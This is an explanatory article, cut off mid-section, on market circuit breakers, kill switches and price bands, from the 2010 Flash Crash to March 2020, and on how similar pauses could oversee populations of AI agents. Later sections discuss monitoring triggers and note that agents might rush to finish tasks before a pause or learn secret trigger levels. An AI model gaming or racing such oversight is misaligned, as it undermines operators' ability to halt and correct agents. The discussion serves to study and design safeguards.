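# Market circuit breakers, kill switches and speed bumps as checks on fast AI agents

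## The Flash Crash of 2010 and action too fast to review

Circuit breakers, kill switches and speed bumps are automatic checks on trading in shares, futures and other financial contracts. A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone for a set time when prices move too far. A kill switch cancels one trader's open orders and blocks new ones. A speed bump adds a fixed delay to messages to the exchange. Exchanges and regulators have added to these checks over several decades, with more urgency once computer programs took over much of the trading, because a program can trade thousands of times before a person notices a problem.

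People who build AI agents now face a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a chain of actions through tools or accounts without a person approving each one. It may send email, change code or spend money, and it can make mistakes faster than anyone can read its log. This problem appeared early in markets and was recorded there in unusual detail, so markets are a reasonable place to look for checks that work and checks that failed.

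In what follows, "circuit breaker" means only the trading halt. The term also has two unrelated uses in computing. Software engineers use it for a pattern in which a program stops calling a service that keeps failing, waits, and then sends a trial call to check whether the service has recovered. In 2024, language model researchers gave the same name to a technique that interrupts a model's internal computation when it starts to lead towards harmful output.

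The standard example of trading too fast for human review is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. US share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes and then recovered, and no news could explain either movement.

### Orders, order books and liquidity

An order is an instruction to buy or sell. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and waits if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades at whatever price is available. The exchange keeps the waiting orders in an order book, the list from which it matches trades. The highest price among the buy orders is the best bid, the lowest among the sell orders is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread.

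Liquidity is the amount a trader can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. If a sale is larger than the quantity waiting at the best bid, the rest sells at the next price down, then the next. A modest sale that would barely move the price in a full order book can push it down many steps in a thin one.

A stop-loss order becomes an order to sell when the price falls to a level the trader chose in advance. Investors use these orders to limit losses. But when many of them are set at similar prices below the current one, each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next.

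High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade many times a second for the firm's own account and hold what they buy only briefly. Many act as intermediaries, buying from people who want to sell now and selling to buyers who arrive a little later.

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that pays out according to the level of the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. It trades only on Globex, the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues point out in *The Flash Crash* that nobody there has a duty to keep offering to buy and sell. SPY, a fund whose shares trade on the stock exchanges, tracks the same index. Arbitrageurs, traders who buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one, normally keep the two prices close.

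### 6 May by the clock

All times are Eastern, an hour ahead of the exchange in Chicago. Bad news about European government debt had unsettled investors since the morning. The fall in early trading was significant but not extraordinary, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the first report by staff of the two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

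At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. The program's one rule, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote from the regulators' final report, was to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The program was simple arithmetic, not an AI agent, and its flaw is easy to see in hindsight. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it aimed to sell 4,500 in the next. If panic then doubled the volume, it aimed to sell 9,000, whatever had happened to the price. Volume also includes contracts that intermediaries trade among themselves, so high volume doesn't prove that there are buyers who want to keep what they buy.

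For several minutes, high-frequency traders, other intermediaries and some longer-term investors absorbed the selling. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis and sold SPY or the underlying shares, which spread the selling pressure from the futures exchange to the stock exchanges.

The fall steepened at about 2:41. By 2:45 the program had sold around 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 buy orders in the E-mini order book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

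*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), given to a House subcommittee five days later by the executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, describes the last second before that point. At 2:45:27 the E-mini stood just under 1,070. Several firms sold, pushing the price down to 1,062. That triggered a stop order for 150 contracts, which pushed the price to 1,058.25 and triggered another stop order for 150 contracts, and the price dropped to 1,056. Together the two orders moved the price six points, on a day when 5.7 million contracts changed hands. The spread, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points.

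Then trading in the E-mini stopped for five seconds. It reopened at 1,056.75 at 2:45:33 and climbed to 1,097 within three minutes. SPY then rose too. By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its level before the drop. The large seller's program kept selling until about 2:51, so it sold the rest of its contracts as the market rose.

### The five-second pause

The exchange calls the mechanism Stop Logic, and it is narrower than a general halt on falling prices. When a trade is about to set off waiting stop orders, the system predicts the prices at which those orders would trade. If those prices are outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points (24 price steps) in either direction, the market enters what the exchange calls a reserve state.

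During the reserve state, traders may enter, change and cancel orders, though by Duffy's account they may not enter new market orders. The matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, executes no trades. After five seconds, it reopens with the same auction that starts each trading day. It gathers the orders that have arrived, sets one opening price, and returns to continuous matching.

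Two features of Stop Logic matter for any comparison with AI agents. It let the exchange pause trading before the next stop orders in a chain could execute. But it acted only on the cascade at the end. It did not respond to a fall that came in small steps, and the E-mini had already lost nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before the pause.

The other feature of the pause is its length, only five seconds. Duffy put the traffic in the busy hour around the crash at more than 3 million system messages, an average of over 800 a second. At that rate, a five-second pause covers some 4,000 messages. That was ample time for programs to send new bids, but not for a person to find out what was going on. CME Group's explanation is that the pause let buyers put orders into an empty book before anyone could trade against it, which doesn't require a human to think. The episode is therefore evidence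 that a pause can let other automated systems catch up, not that it gives people a chance to review.

The timing of the recovery suggests that the pause caused it, and the regulators, the exchange, and Kirilenko and colleagues all connect the two. Stop Logic had already triggered in the E-mini several times, including during the financial crisis in autumn 2008. But there was only one crash, and nobody can rerun it without the pause. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies another possible cause of the recovery in the public record of SPY trades. Reports of some trades had started to arrive late at about the time the crash began, so traders were looking at increasingly outdated prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required a label marking those trades as late. The labels appeared shortly after the pause, and the recovery began immediately after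 the labels appeared.

On that account, traders came back because they could again tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues call the finding preliminary and tenuous. They also leave open the possibility that the pause allowed the data to catch up, in which case it was necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. The pause probably helped, but how much is unknown.

### Shares and funds that kept falling

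The stock exchanges had no common mechanism for pausing trading in a single share. They did have market-wide halts, but the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10%, and at that time of day only a 20% fall would have stopped trading. So while the E-mini recovered, many single shares and exchange-traded funds (funds, such as SPY, whose own shares trade on an exchange) kept falling for minutes.

The CFTC and SEC staff found that, at their lows, about 86% of securities were down less than 10% from their 2:40 p.m. prices. Others traded briefly at extreme prices. Accenture, the consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49, and $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40. Many of these trades came from retail customers, whose stop-loss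 orders had turned into orders to sell at any price.

Stub quotes made a price of one cent possible. Firms required to quote prices at all times could technically comply by posting a bid so low that they never expected anyone to accept it. Once the higher bids were gone, the stub quote was the best bid left, and the exchange's computers matched market orders against it as they would against any other.

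One check, the New York Stock Exchange's liquidity replenishment point, may have made things worse. Like the pause in Chicago, it was meant to give new orders time to arrive, in this case by slowing trading in a share after a sharp move. But other venues kept trading the same shares at full speed. Duffy told Congress that orders had gone to less liquid venues and deepened the fall in some shares. In their first report, the regulators' staff set out both that view and the opposite one, that the slowdown drew in buyers who absorbed some of the selling, and did not choose between them. Duffy had a product to defend, since he was recommending that other markets adopt Stop Logic, but the two markets did differ in structure. Every E-mini trade has to pass through a single matching engine, so a pause there stops all trading in the contract. When a share trades on a dozen venues, a pause at one of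 them only changes where the trading happens. Engineers would call the E-mini's matching engine a control point, a place that every action must pass and where someone can hold or refuse it, and the shares had no equivalent.

Links between the venues were also failing for other reasons. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges declared "self-help" against NYSE Arca, meaning they stopped sending it orders because it had been slow to respond. Arca was the main exchange for almost all exchange-traded funds, and these funds made up about 70% of the securities that had trades cancelled afterwards. The staff listed this only as a possible connection.

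The stock exchanges repaired the damage by cancelling trades. They declared trades at 60% or more from the 2:40 price erroneous and undid them, so sellers kept their shares and buyers kept their money. They could do this because in 2010 shares and money changed hands some days after a trade, and the exchanges knew both parties. This was unfair to some traders. Someone who had sold at 55% below the earlier price got nothing back, and someone who had bought near the bottom and resold at a normal price could have the purchase cancelled but still be bound by the resale. In a statement of 1 October 2010, CME Group asked for uniform standards set in advance, and the regulators' staff also wanted a more predictable procedure. CME itself cancelled no trades that day, and even its lowest prices had stayed fairly close to reasonable ones.

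In the years after the crash, regulators set price bands for individual stocks (called limit up-limit down), lowered the triggers for market-wide halts, and required brokers with market access to check orders before they reach an exchange.

### The dispute over causes

Stop Logic responds to prices, so it could act before anyone knew what had caused the crash. The crash lasted a few minutes, but the investigation took months. According to the dates in CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the staff published preliminary findings after twelve days and final ones on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash, and the government named a new suspect in 2015.

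The final report focused on the large sell program, which used a crude rule to carry out a very big sale in a market that was already volatile and short of liquidity. CME Group objected that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume in the E-mini. It also said that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

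The figures fit the official timeline, which has about 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts still unsold at 2:45. They prove less than CME Group wanted. A share of the day's volume is the wrong measure when the whole buying side of the book has shrunk to about a thousand contracts, and a seller can empty a book well before the steepest part of the fall. But the 5% figure does count against any story in which the program alone drove the price down in the final minutes. Others were selling much more by then. (The program may have lagged behind its own 9% target because it worked from the previous minute's volume while volume was shooting up.)

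Suspicion also fell on the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. They identified intermediaries as accounts that traded a lot over the first three days without building up large positions, and divided them into High Frequency Traders and slower Market Makers. Then they compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. This relationship changed during the crash for the Market Makers but not for the High Frequency Traders.

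That result shows that the fast traders' programs did not malfunction or switch to some predatory mode. But the combined net holdings of all the intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days, so they were not going to absorb a program to sell 75,000. Because their programs behaved on 6 May as they did on quieter days, monitoring each of them for abnormal behaviour would not have revealed a problem.

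In a *Management Science* paper also called *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen present what they call "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage across markets broke down before prices did. Menkveld explains the reasoning in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (2017). Normally, a large seller in one market reaches buyers everywhere, because arbitrageurs buy from the seller and resell elsewhere. When arbitrageurs stop, the seller reaches only the buyers in that one market, and the same sale pushes the price down much further.

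The sign of such a breakdown is noticeably different prices for the same security in different places. Menkveld and Yueshen found unusually large gaps seconds before the crash in the E-mini and SPY, and in the 31 index shares that crashed hardest. The shares in which the gaps first opened were also the first to crash, according to Yueshen's summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. At the worst moment a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY, but hardly anyone did. On this account the breakdown also hurt the big seller, which Menkveld and Yueshen estimate lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling into a market cut off from the others.

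This explanation is compatible with the official account. A sale of that size needs other markets to absorb it, so the broken links would explain why a firm that had hedged on a similar scale before, as the preliminary report notes, met with disaster this time. But this explanation doesn't show why the arbitrageurs stopped.

The suspect in 2015 was Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London as the only employee of his own company. He was charged with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they are filled, so that other traders see a false picture of supply and demand. In its complaint, the CFTC (2015) alleged that his orders contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash.

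The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes how Sarao's program kept several very large sell orders in the book, a few price steps above the best ask, and moved them whenever the price moved so that they would not trade. On 6 May it ran continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m., and at the end it was showing 3,600 contracts for sale, almost as many as on the entire buying side. Sarao also placed 135 other large sell orders by hand up to 2:45 and cancelled nearly all of them. He admitted all this, as well as contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book and creating artificial prices at several times that day. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in a separate criminal case, as CFTC's *Federal Court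 in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports. The judge in that case sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors themselves asked for no more prison time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Sarao's admission in a settlement is good evidence of what he did, but weaker evidence that his orders caused the crash. The court found that they had distorted the price that day, but not that they had caused the crash, and no trial tested whether they had. Aldrich and colleagues tested this using order-book data at millisecond intervals. They confirmed that sell orders had built up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the market. Across a range of sample days, they found that imbalances that far from the market price had almost no effect on later prices.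 They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash and agreed with the regulators' original account.

They also acknowledge that no later study can tell from the order data whether some trading programs monitored the deep part of the book and left the market because of Sarao's orders there, since nobody outside the firms knows what data their programs used. The large sale into a thinning market remains the best-supported explanation for the crash, and the broken links between markets are a likely reason prices fell so far.

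## Trading halts

The five-second pause on 6 May 2010 covered one futures contract, whereas a market-wide halt stops trading in all US shares and share options at once and lasts long enough for people to respond. The exchanges adopted the rule for market-wide halts in 1988, and price falls triggered it on five days between then and the end of 2020.

### The US rule and where it came from

U.S. stock exchanges halt trading for at least 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) from the previous trading day's close. At 20% (Level 3), they close until the next trading day. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), Levels 1 and 2 apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. Eastern time, while Level 3 applies at any time. Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. If the index recovers after a Level 1 halt and then drops to 7% below the previous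 close again, trading continues unless the loss reaches 13%.

During a halt, traders can cancel waiting orders and send new ones to a share's home exchange, which collects them for a reopening auction at a single price. On the New York Stock Exchange, a person may run that auction by hand, which can take longer than the 15-minute halt. According to CME Group's *S&P 500 Price Limits*, S&P 500 futures reopen ten minutes into the halt, so share traders can watch a live price for the market as a whole during the last five minutes.

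Levels 1 and 2 cover a shrinking part of the trading day. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the SEC let Nasdaq extend its trading from 16 to 23 hours a day, five days a week, after approving similar plans from two other exchanges. Levels 1 and 2 apply for just under six of those hours. For overnight trading, regulators have so far used price bands instead. In August, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved these bands on a temporary basis.

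The first version of the rule followed the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 508 points, or 22.6%, in a day. It stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers*, a post by the US stock exchange IEX, quotes the rule's original aims, which included an "enhanced opportunity to assess information" in extreme markets.

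In 1988 the two triggers were equivalent to falls of 12% and 19%. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the present rule permanent, recounts that by July 1996 share prices had risen so far that the lower trigger, 250 points, was only 4.5%. Regulators raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points early in 1997. On 27 October 1997 the Dow lost 350 points, about 4.5%, and trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. for half an hour. By 3:30 the loss had reached 550 points, about 7%, which closed the market for the day. The industry concluded that falls of this size didn't justify a halt.

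The next year, the triggers changed from point drops to percentage drops of 10%, 20% and 30%. The Dow fell less than 10% in the Flash Crash, so the crash did not trigger a market-wide halt. In 2012 the SEC approved today's lower percentages, replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500 as the benchmark, and cut the shorter halts to 15 minutes.

### What a pause can buy

A halt can allow time for buyers to arrive, for people to think, or for someone to find a fault. These purposes need pauses of very different lengths.

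Buyers can respond fastest if they are programs. In 2010, CME's Stop Logic paused trading for five seconds, which was long enough for new bids to reach an almost empty order book. CME also uses Velocity Logic, which briefly suspends matching in a contract when its price moves too far within a short window. It can therefore catch a fast fall that comes in many small steps, the kind that Stop Logic let through.

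People need minutes to assess the state of the market, and the SEC defends the 15-minute halt as giving traders that time. During each halt in March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange was on a conference call with the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearing houses. It opened the call before the index had fallen 7% and kept it open until every share was trading again. Fifteen minutes is also enough for a trading desk to call its clients and cancel orders, but it is probably too short for a pension fund to reconsider what it owns.

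Such a pause could stop a fall altogether. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some market falls to bank runs. In a run, people sell because they expect others to sell, and the price keeps falling even if nothing is wrong with the companies. A pause gives sellers time to notice that nothing is wrong. But if prices are falling because of real bad news, people will still have reason to sell when trading resumes.

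Finding a fault can take far longer than any of these pauses. The official account of the Flash Crash took almost five months. A 15-minute halt ends on a timer, whether or not anyone understands what happened. Only Level 3 leaves a whole night for investigation, and the US market has never reached it.

### The magnet effect

The main argument against halts is that traders sell early when they expect one, which pushes the market toward the level that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose the S&P 500 is down 6%. A fund that planned to sell in the afternoon knows that it won't be able to once the index is down 7%, and it can't know the price at which trading will resume, so it sells now. Other holders reason the same way, and people who would normally buy during a fall hold back because they too could get stuck. The extra selling pushes the index down 7% sooner than the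 news alone would have, and perhaps on a day when it would otherwise have stopped at 6.5%.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of the effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, then looked for it in trading data. The details and numbers here come from an earlier draft with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017).

The model has one stock, which pays out at the end of the day, and two investors, who disagree about how fast the expected payout will grow. News about the payout arrives continuously and at random. In the main example, one investor has correct beliefs and owns 90% of the wealth. The other owns 10% and is too pessimistic by 2 percentage points over the day. The first investor, who is more optimistic, borrows from the second to buy extra shares.

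While trading continues, the price is an average of the two investors' valuations, weighted by their wealth:

P = 1 / (w₁/P₁ + w₂/P₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the fractions of total wealth the two investors hold, and P₁ and P₂ are the prices each would set alone. If the optimist holds 90% of the wealth and values the share at 100, and the pessimist holds 10% and values it at 98, the price is about 99.80.

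A halt in this model lasts until the end of the day. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares, and then can't sell them, might lose everything, and the model's investors treat ruin as infinitely bad. So nobody will enter the halt with borrowed money. The optimist has to sell the shares bought with borrowed money, and the price has to fall until the pessimist is content to put all of their own wealth into the share. That price is 98, the lower of the two valuations, however little the pessimist owns. Both investors can foresee this, so the optimist starts selling, and the price starts falling, before the halt is triggered.

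Without a halt rule, the share's daily volatility peaks at about 3.2%. With a halt triggered by a 5% fall, it reaches 6% at the trigger if the fall comes a quarter of the way through the day. It reaches 4.5% if the fall comes three-quarters of the way through, because investors then face a shorter wait. The rule also makes the price more likely to hit the trigger within a given time, such as the next 10, 30 or 90 minutes, which is how the draft defines the magnet effect. Days on which the price ranges over more than 6.5% become rarer, but days with a range between 4.5% and 6.5% become more common.

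It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a real market. The closure in the model is much more like a Level 3 halt than a 15-minute pause. Chen and colleagues also deliberately began with a market that has no panics, stub quotes or late data, so a halt has few problems to fix. They present the model as a way to measure the drawbacks of halts.

The result behind the 6% figure also depends on the model's assumptions. One variant in the draft replaces continuous news with 500 small steps, which limits how much an investor can lose during the halt. The effect is about as large as before when the optimist starts with 30% or 60% of the wealth. At 90%, the split in the main example, it reverses, and the halt rule raises prices and lowers volatility. The model shows that rational traders can produce a magnet effect, but whether they will depends on how wealth is divided between them and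 how much they could lose while the market is shut. Results from other models also conflict, though the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy judges that in most of them any stoppage is worse than unimpeded trading.

The test on real data used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article for MIT's business school, explains that the researchers measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger. Volatility rose as that distance shrank, and rose faster close to the trigger. Trading volume also rose, and sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises. These results fit the model. But large falls tend to be volatile under any rules, and the US halt rule was in force throughout, so the sample includes no trading without it for comparison.

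### China, January 2016

Critics of trading halts cite China's experience most often. After Chinese stocks fell sharply in 2015, the country's securities regulator introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index hit both triggers. It fell from the first to the second seven minutes after trading reopened, according to the 2017 draft by Chen and colleagues. On 7 January it hit both again, and the whole trading day lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

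The design made a repeat likely. The triggers were close to the size of ordinary bad days in a volatile market, and only two percentage points separated the pause from the closure, compared with 13 between the first pause and the closure in the US. Traders returning from the 15-minute halt knew that a further fall of 2% would stop everyone from trading until the next day. Hui Chen, the finance professor who led the modelling work, told Vereckey that triggers should be wide relative to a market's normal volatility and that tight ones are likely to backfire.

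However, a market can also fall twice in one session because bad news continues, so two falls don't prove a magnet effect. South Korea's main index triggered its circuit breaker twice on 23 June 2026 and closed nearly 10% down. Saxo's *Korea hits double circuit breaker as AI trade corrects* (2026), a broker's note, attributes the fall to worries about AI companies, regulatory pressure on leveraged products, and investors unwinding positions that had risen too fast.

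Closer studies of the Chinese data have produced mixed results. Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, examined high-frequency data on Chinese stock index futures. When a halt was imminent, a price fall was no more likely than before and volatility stayed level, which counts against the simple version of the magnet effect. But sudden price jumps became significantly more likely. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concentrated on the two days of halts and concluded that the halts delayed the market in reaching a new price and added to volatility. Because there were only two such days, and the market was nervous on both, this second finding is weak evidence about better-designed rules.

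### The four US halts of March 2020

The present US rule first halted trading in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The S&P 500 reached Level 1 on four days that month but did not reach Level 2.

| Day | Index reached −7% | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
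| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The times and closing figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading and investment firms. The lows come from the SEC order.

The four halts worked mechanically. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. A small number of options trades, about 5,000, went through after the halts had begun, and the exchanges cancelled them.

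It is much less clear whether the halts calmed the market. The Working Group concluded that they had, because the second-to-second volatility of quoted prices fell or levelled off afterwards. The SEC accepted that the halts had done no apparent harm but called the evidence of calming inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was hardly any earlier trading to compare. US share prices are also usually most volatile at the start of the day and settle during the morning, with or without a halt. For some shares, volatility rose after trading resumed.

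The Working Group also looked for a magnet effect at 7% and 13% and found none. According to the SEC's summary, the group based this conclusion on where the falls ended. On four days the index fell past 7% and stopped at various levels below that, none of them at 13%. On 11 March it fell 6.07% and rebounded before reaching the trigger. But the index fell at least 6% on only five days in the period the group examined, and on four of those it went on to 7%. Five days are too few to establish or rule out a magnet effect of moderate size.

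The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, published a more detailed test using intraday trade and quote data. Its researchers found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, whereas a magnet effect would have made them rush to sell. After trading resumed, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The WFE is not neutral, because its members run the halts, but its analysis of behaviour just before the halts is a more direct test than the Working Group's.

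March 2020 gives all of these studies roughly one good observation for testing the magnet effect in the US, and more data from the same four days can't change that. The magnet argument is about traders who watch the market approach the trigger and act before it gets there. On 16 March the market reached the trigger after one second of regular trading, before most S&P 500 shares had opened. On 9 and 12 March it took about five minutes. On all three days the futures had already fallen to their own overnight limit, which was then 5%, so anyone who looked at them knew before the opening that a halt was likely. The market slid towards 7% over a couple of hours of normal trading only on 18 March.

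Chen drew a different lesson from that month. Prices were falling because a pandemic was closing the economy, and Chen told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the trigger. On that view, the market would probably have been fine without the halts, and a better rule would use direct signs of disorder as well as a price fall. Winkelmann (2025), in work on E-mini futures, similarly says that a simple trigger is easy to understand but can keep prices from reflecting real news as it arrives.

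### A pause for a whole population of agents

The equivalent of a trading halt for AI agents would pause every agent on a platform at once, regardless of who owned it or whether it had done anything wrong.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, December 2025) proposed such a pause. It starts from a guess that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of specialised agents that pass work to one another, with no single agent able to do everything. Testing each agent separately for safety could then miss what the group can do. The paper proposes that agents deal with one another inside controlled markets, with monitored gateways to the internet and to real financial systems. Circuit breakers are one of the safeguards inside those markets.

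In the scheme's mildest tier, the system automatically raises the cost of each transaction or limits how often particular fast-moving agents may call outside services, either for a few agents or in one part of the market. The most severe tier pauses all non-essential activity everywhere. For a sudden jump in what the agents can do together, the paper adds steps in between: quarantining the agents concerned, rationing their computing power, or switching off risky kinds of tool, such as those that let agents modify themselves.

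The paper lists four measurements that could set off the circuit breakers: volatility, a rapid rise in the number of transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. Its section on circuit breakers sets no threshold for any of them.

The proposal differs most from the stock market rule in how a pause ends. A Level 1 halt ends after 15 minutes. Under the proposal, the halt sends the anomaly to overseers, and full operation resumes only after they have classified it and, if necessary, contained it. This pause is meant to give them time to find a fault, which is mostly not the purpose of market halts. That suits agents better, since an agent with a faulty instruction will go on following it after a 15-minute halt. But the pause has no fixed length, and it does more harm the longer the analysis takes. An operator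 under pressure from thousands of customers will want to restart early. It would help to decide in advance how much the overseers have to know before a restart. They may only need to know which agents to leave switched off, which is far easier to work out than what caused the trouble.

The pause also has to reach everything. In March 2020 some options kept trading after the halts began, even though the exchanges had been rehearsing halts for years. Agents make this harder because they delegate. An agent that stops may have already handed parts of its task to five others, perhaps on other platforms. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to track every sub-task that an agent starts or delegates within the controlled market, and to have a safe way of resuming if the interruption turns out to be unwarranted. (Whether it is safe to stop an agent halfway through a task is a separate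 problem, which a later section takes up.)

A magnet effect among agents is also possible, though nobody has measured one. In markets, the fear of being stuck drives the effect, and an agent could also be stuck, for example with a booking half made or a deadline approaching. An agent that puts a high value on finishing its task has a reason to hurry when it notices a pause coming. If the trigger is the number of transactions, hurrying brings the pause closer. The milder tiers could make this worse, because every capable agent would see from a sudden rise in transaction costs that the system is under strain. They could also prevent it, because higher costs discourage the activity that the trigger counts. Which effect is stronger would depend on how urgent the agents' tasks are and how steeply the costs rise.

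The paper recommends keeping the details of monitoring and oversight secret from the agents, so that they can't game them. Traders can race to beat a trigger only if they know its level, so secrecy would weaken the magnet effect. Stock markets instead make their triggers public and require large firms to take part in a test of the halt every year, which helps to explain why March 2020 went smoothly. An operator could publish what happens during a pause, so that everyone can prepare, but keep the trigger level secret. Agents that go through a few pauses might still learn roughly what the level is.

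### What number would stand in for the index?

The S&P 500 is a good trigger partly because it is calculated from prices that people have just paid, so distorting it costs real money. It also combines hundreds of companies, so one erratic share barely moves it. The Working Group considered using a traded product such as SPY or the E-mini but decided against it, because a temporary shortage of buyers can distort the price of a single product. The index's long history also shows which falls are abnormal. By the SEC's account of the Working Group's study, the S&P 500 had lost 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962.

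None of the measurements that Tomašev and colleagues list has all of these properties. The number of transactions is the easiest to count, but it has little to do with harm. It would surge on a busy shopping day but hardly change if one agent deleted a company's records. The program that sold 75,000 E-minis in 2010 had a similar flaw, because it sold more when volume was high. The share of computing power held by one group is closer to the main risk the paper describes, and cloud companies already meter it. But a large legitimate job looks the same from outside as a harmful one, and a group of agents spread over many accounts might not show up at all. Counting new tools first requires a rule for when a tool is new.

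If agents pay one another for services, an operator could build a price index from those payments. The index would show a collapse in the agents' market, much as the S&P 500 shows one in the stock market. It would not show agents cooperating on something harmful, because prices could stay stable while they did so. Reversed payments, failed security checks and complaints track actual damage more closely, but reversals and complaints tend to come after the damage is done.

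The problem is less serious for the mild tiers. If a crude measure slows down a few hundred agents by mistake, the harm is small and the operator can lift the limit within minutes. Pausing everything requires much better evidence, and there is no equivalent of the index to provide it.

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in a June speech, *Agents of change*, that AI trading agents which respond in similar ways to the same prompts could make a fall in prices worse. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents' design lead to herding. Breeden said such work could explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

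The speech doesn't specify a trigger, and the condition is hard to test. A price index shows that the market is falling, but a guardrail against faulty AI models also requires knowing why. A guardrail that responds to prices alone would work the same way as the existing halt, stopping human traders along with the agents. To stop only the agents, exchanges would need to know which orders come from them, and someone would have to judge within minutes that their models were at fault.

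Any trigger for agents would also need regular revision. A 250-point threshold in the Dow represented a 12% fall at first but only a 4.5% fall eight years later, because share prices had risen. Agents' activity could grow far faster than share prices did, so a fixed limit on actions per minute might be out of date within months. Setting the limit relative to the previous week's traffic would solve this, but it would also let through a harmful increase that was slow enough.

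## Price bands on single stocks

A market-wide halt is triggered by moves in an index, so it doesn't protect a single share whose price collapses while the index holds up. Accenture traded at one cent on 6 May 2010 without any halt. US exchanges now use limit up-limit down (LULD) price bands, which block trades in a share at prices too far above or below its recent average.

Before adopting price bands, the exchanges tried a simpler rule. From June 2010, a share whose price moved 10% within five minutes stopped trading for five minutes. Moore (2010), in *Circuit breakers, yes. But how about the market breakers?*, describes the first weeks. The first halt came when Washington Post shares jumped from $460 to $919.18. About two weeks later, Citigroup stopped trading after a trade at $3.31, when the shares had been trading at around $3.80. The exchanges cancelled the trades in both cases, which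 points to the rule's weakness, since it could halt trading only after a bad trade had happened, while a price band blocks the trade itself.

Bands replaced these halts from April 2013, at first as a pilot. The SEC made them permanent in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

### From the average price to the pause

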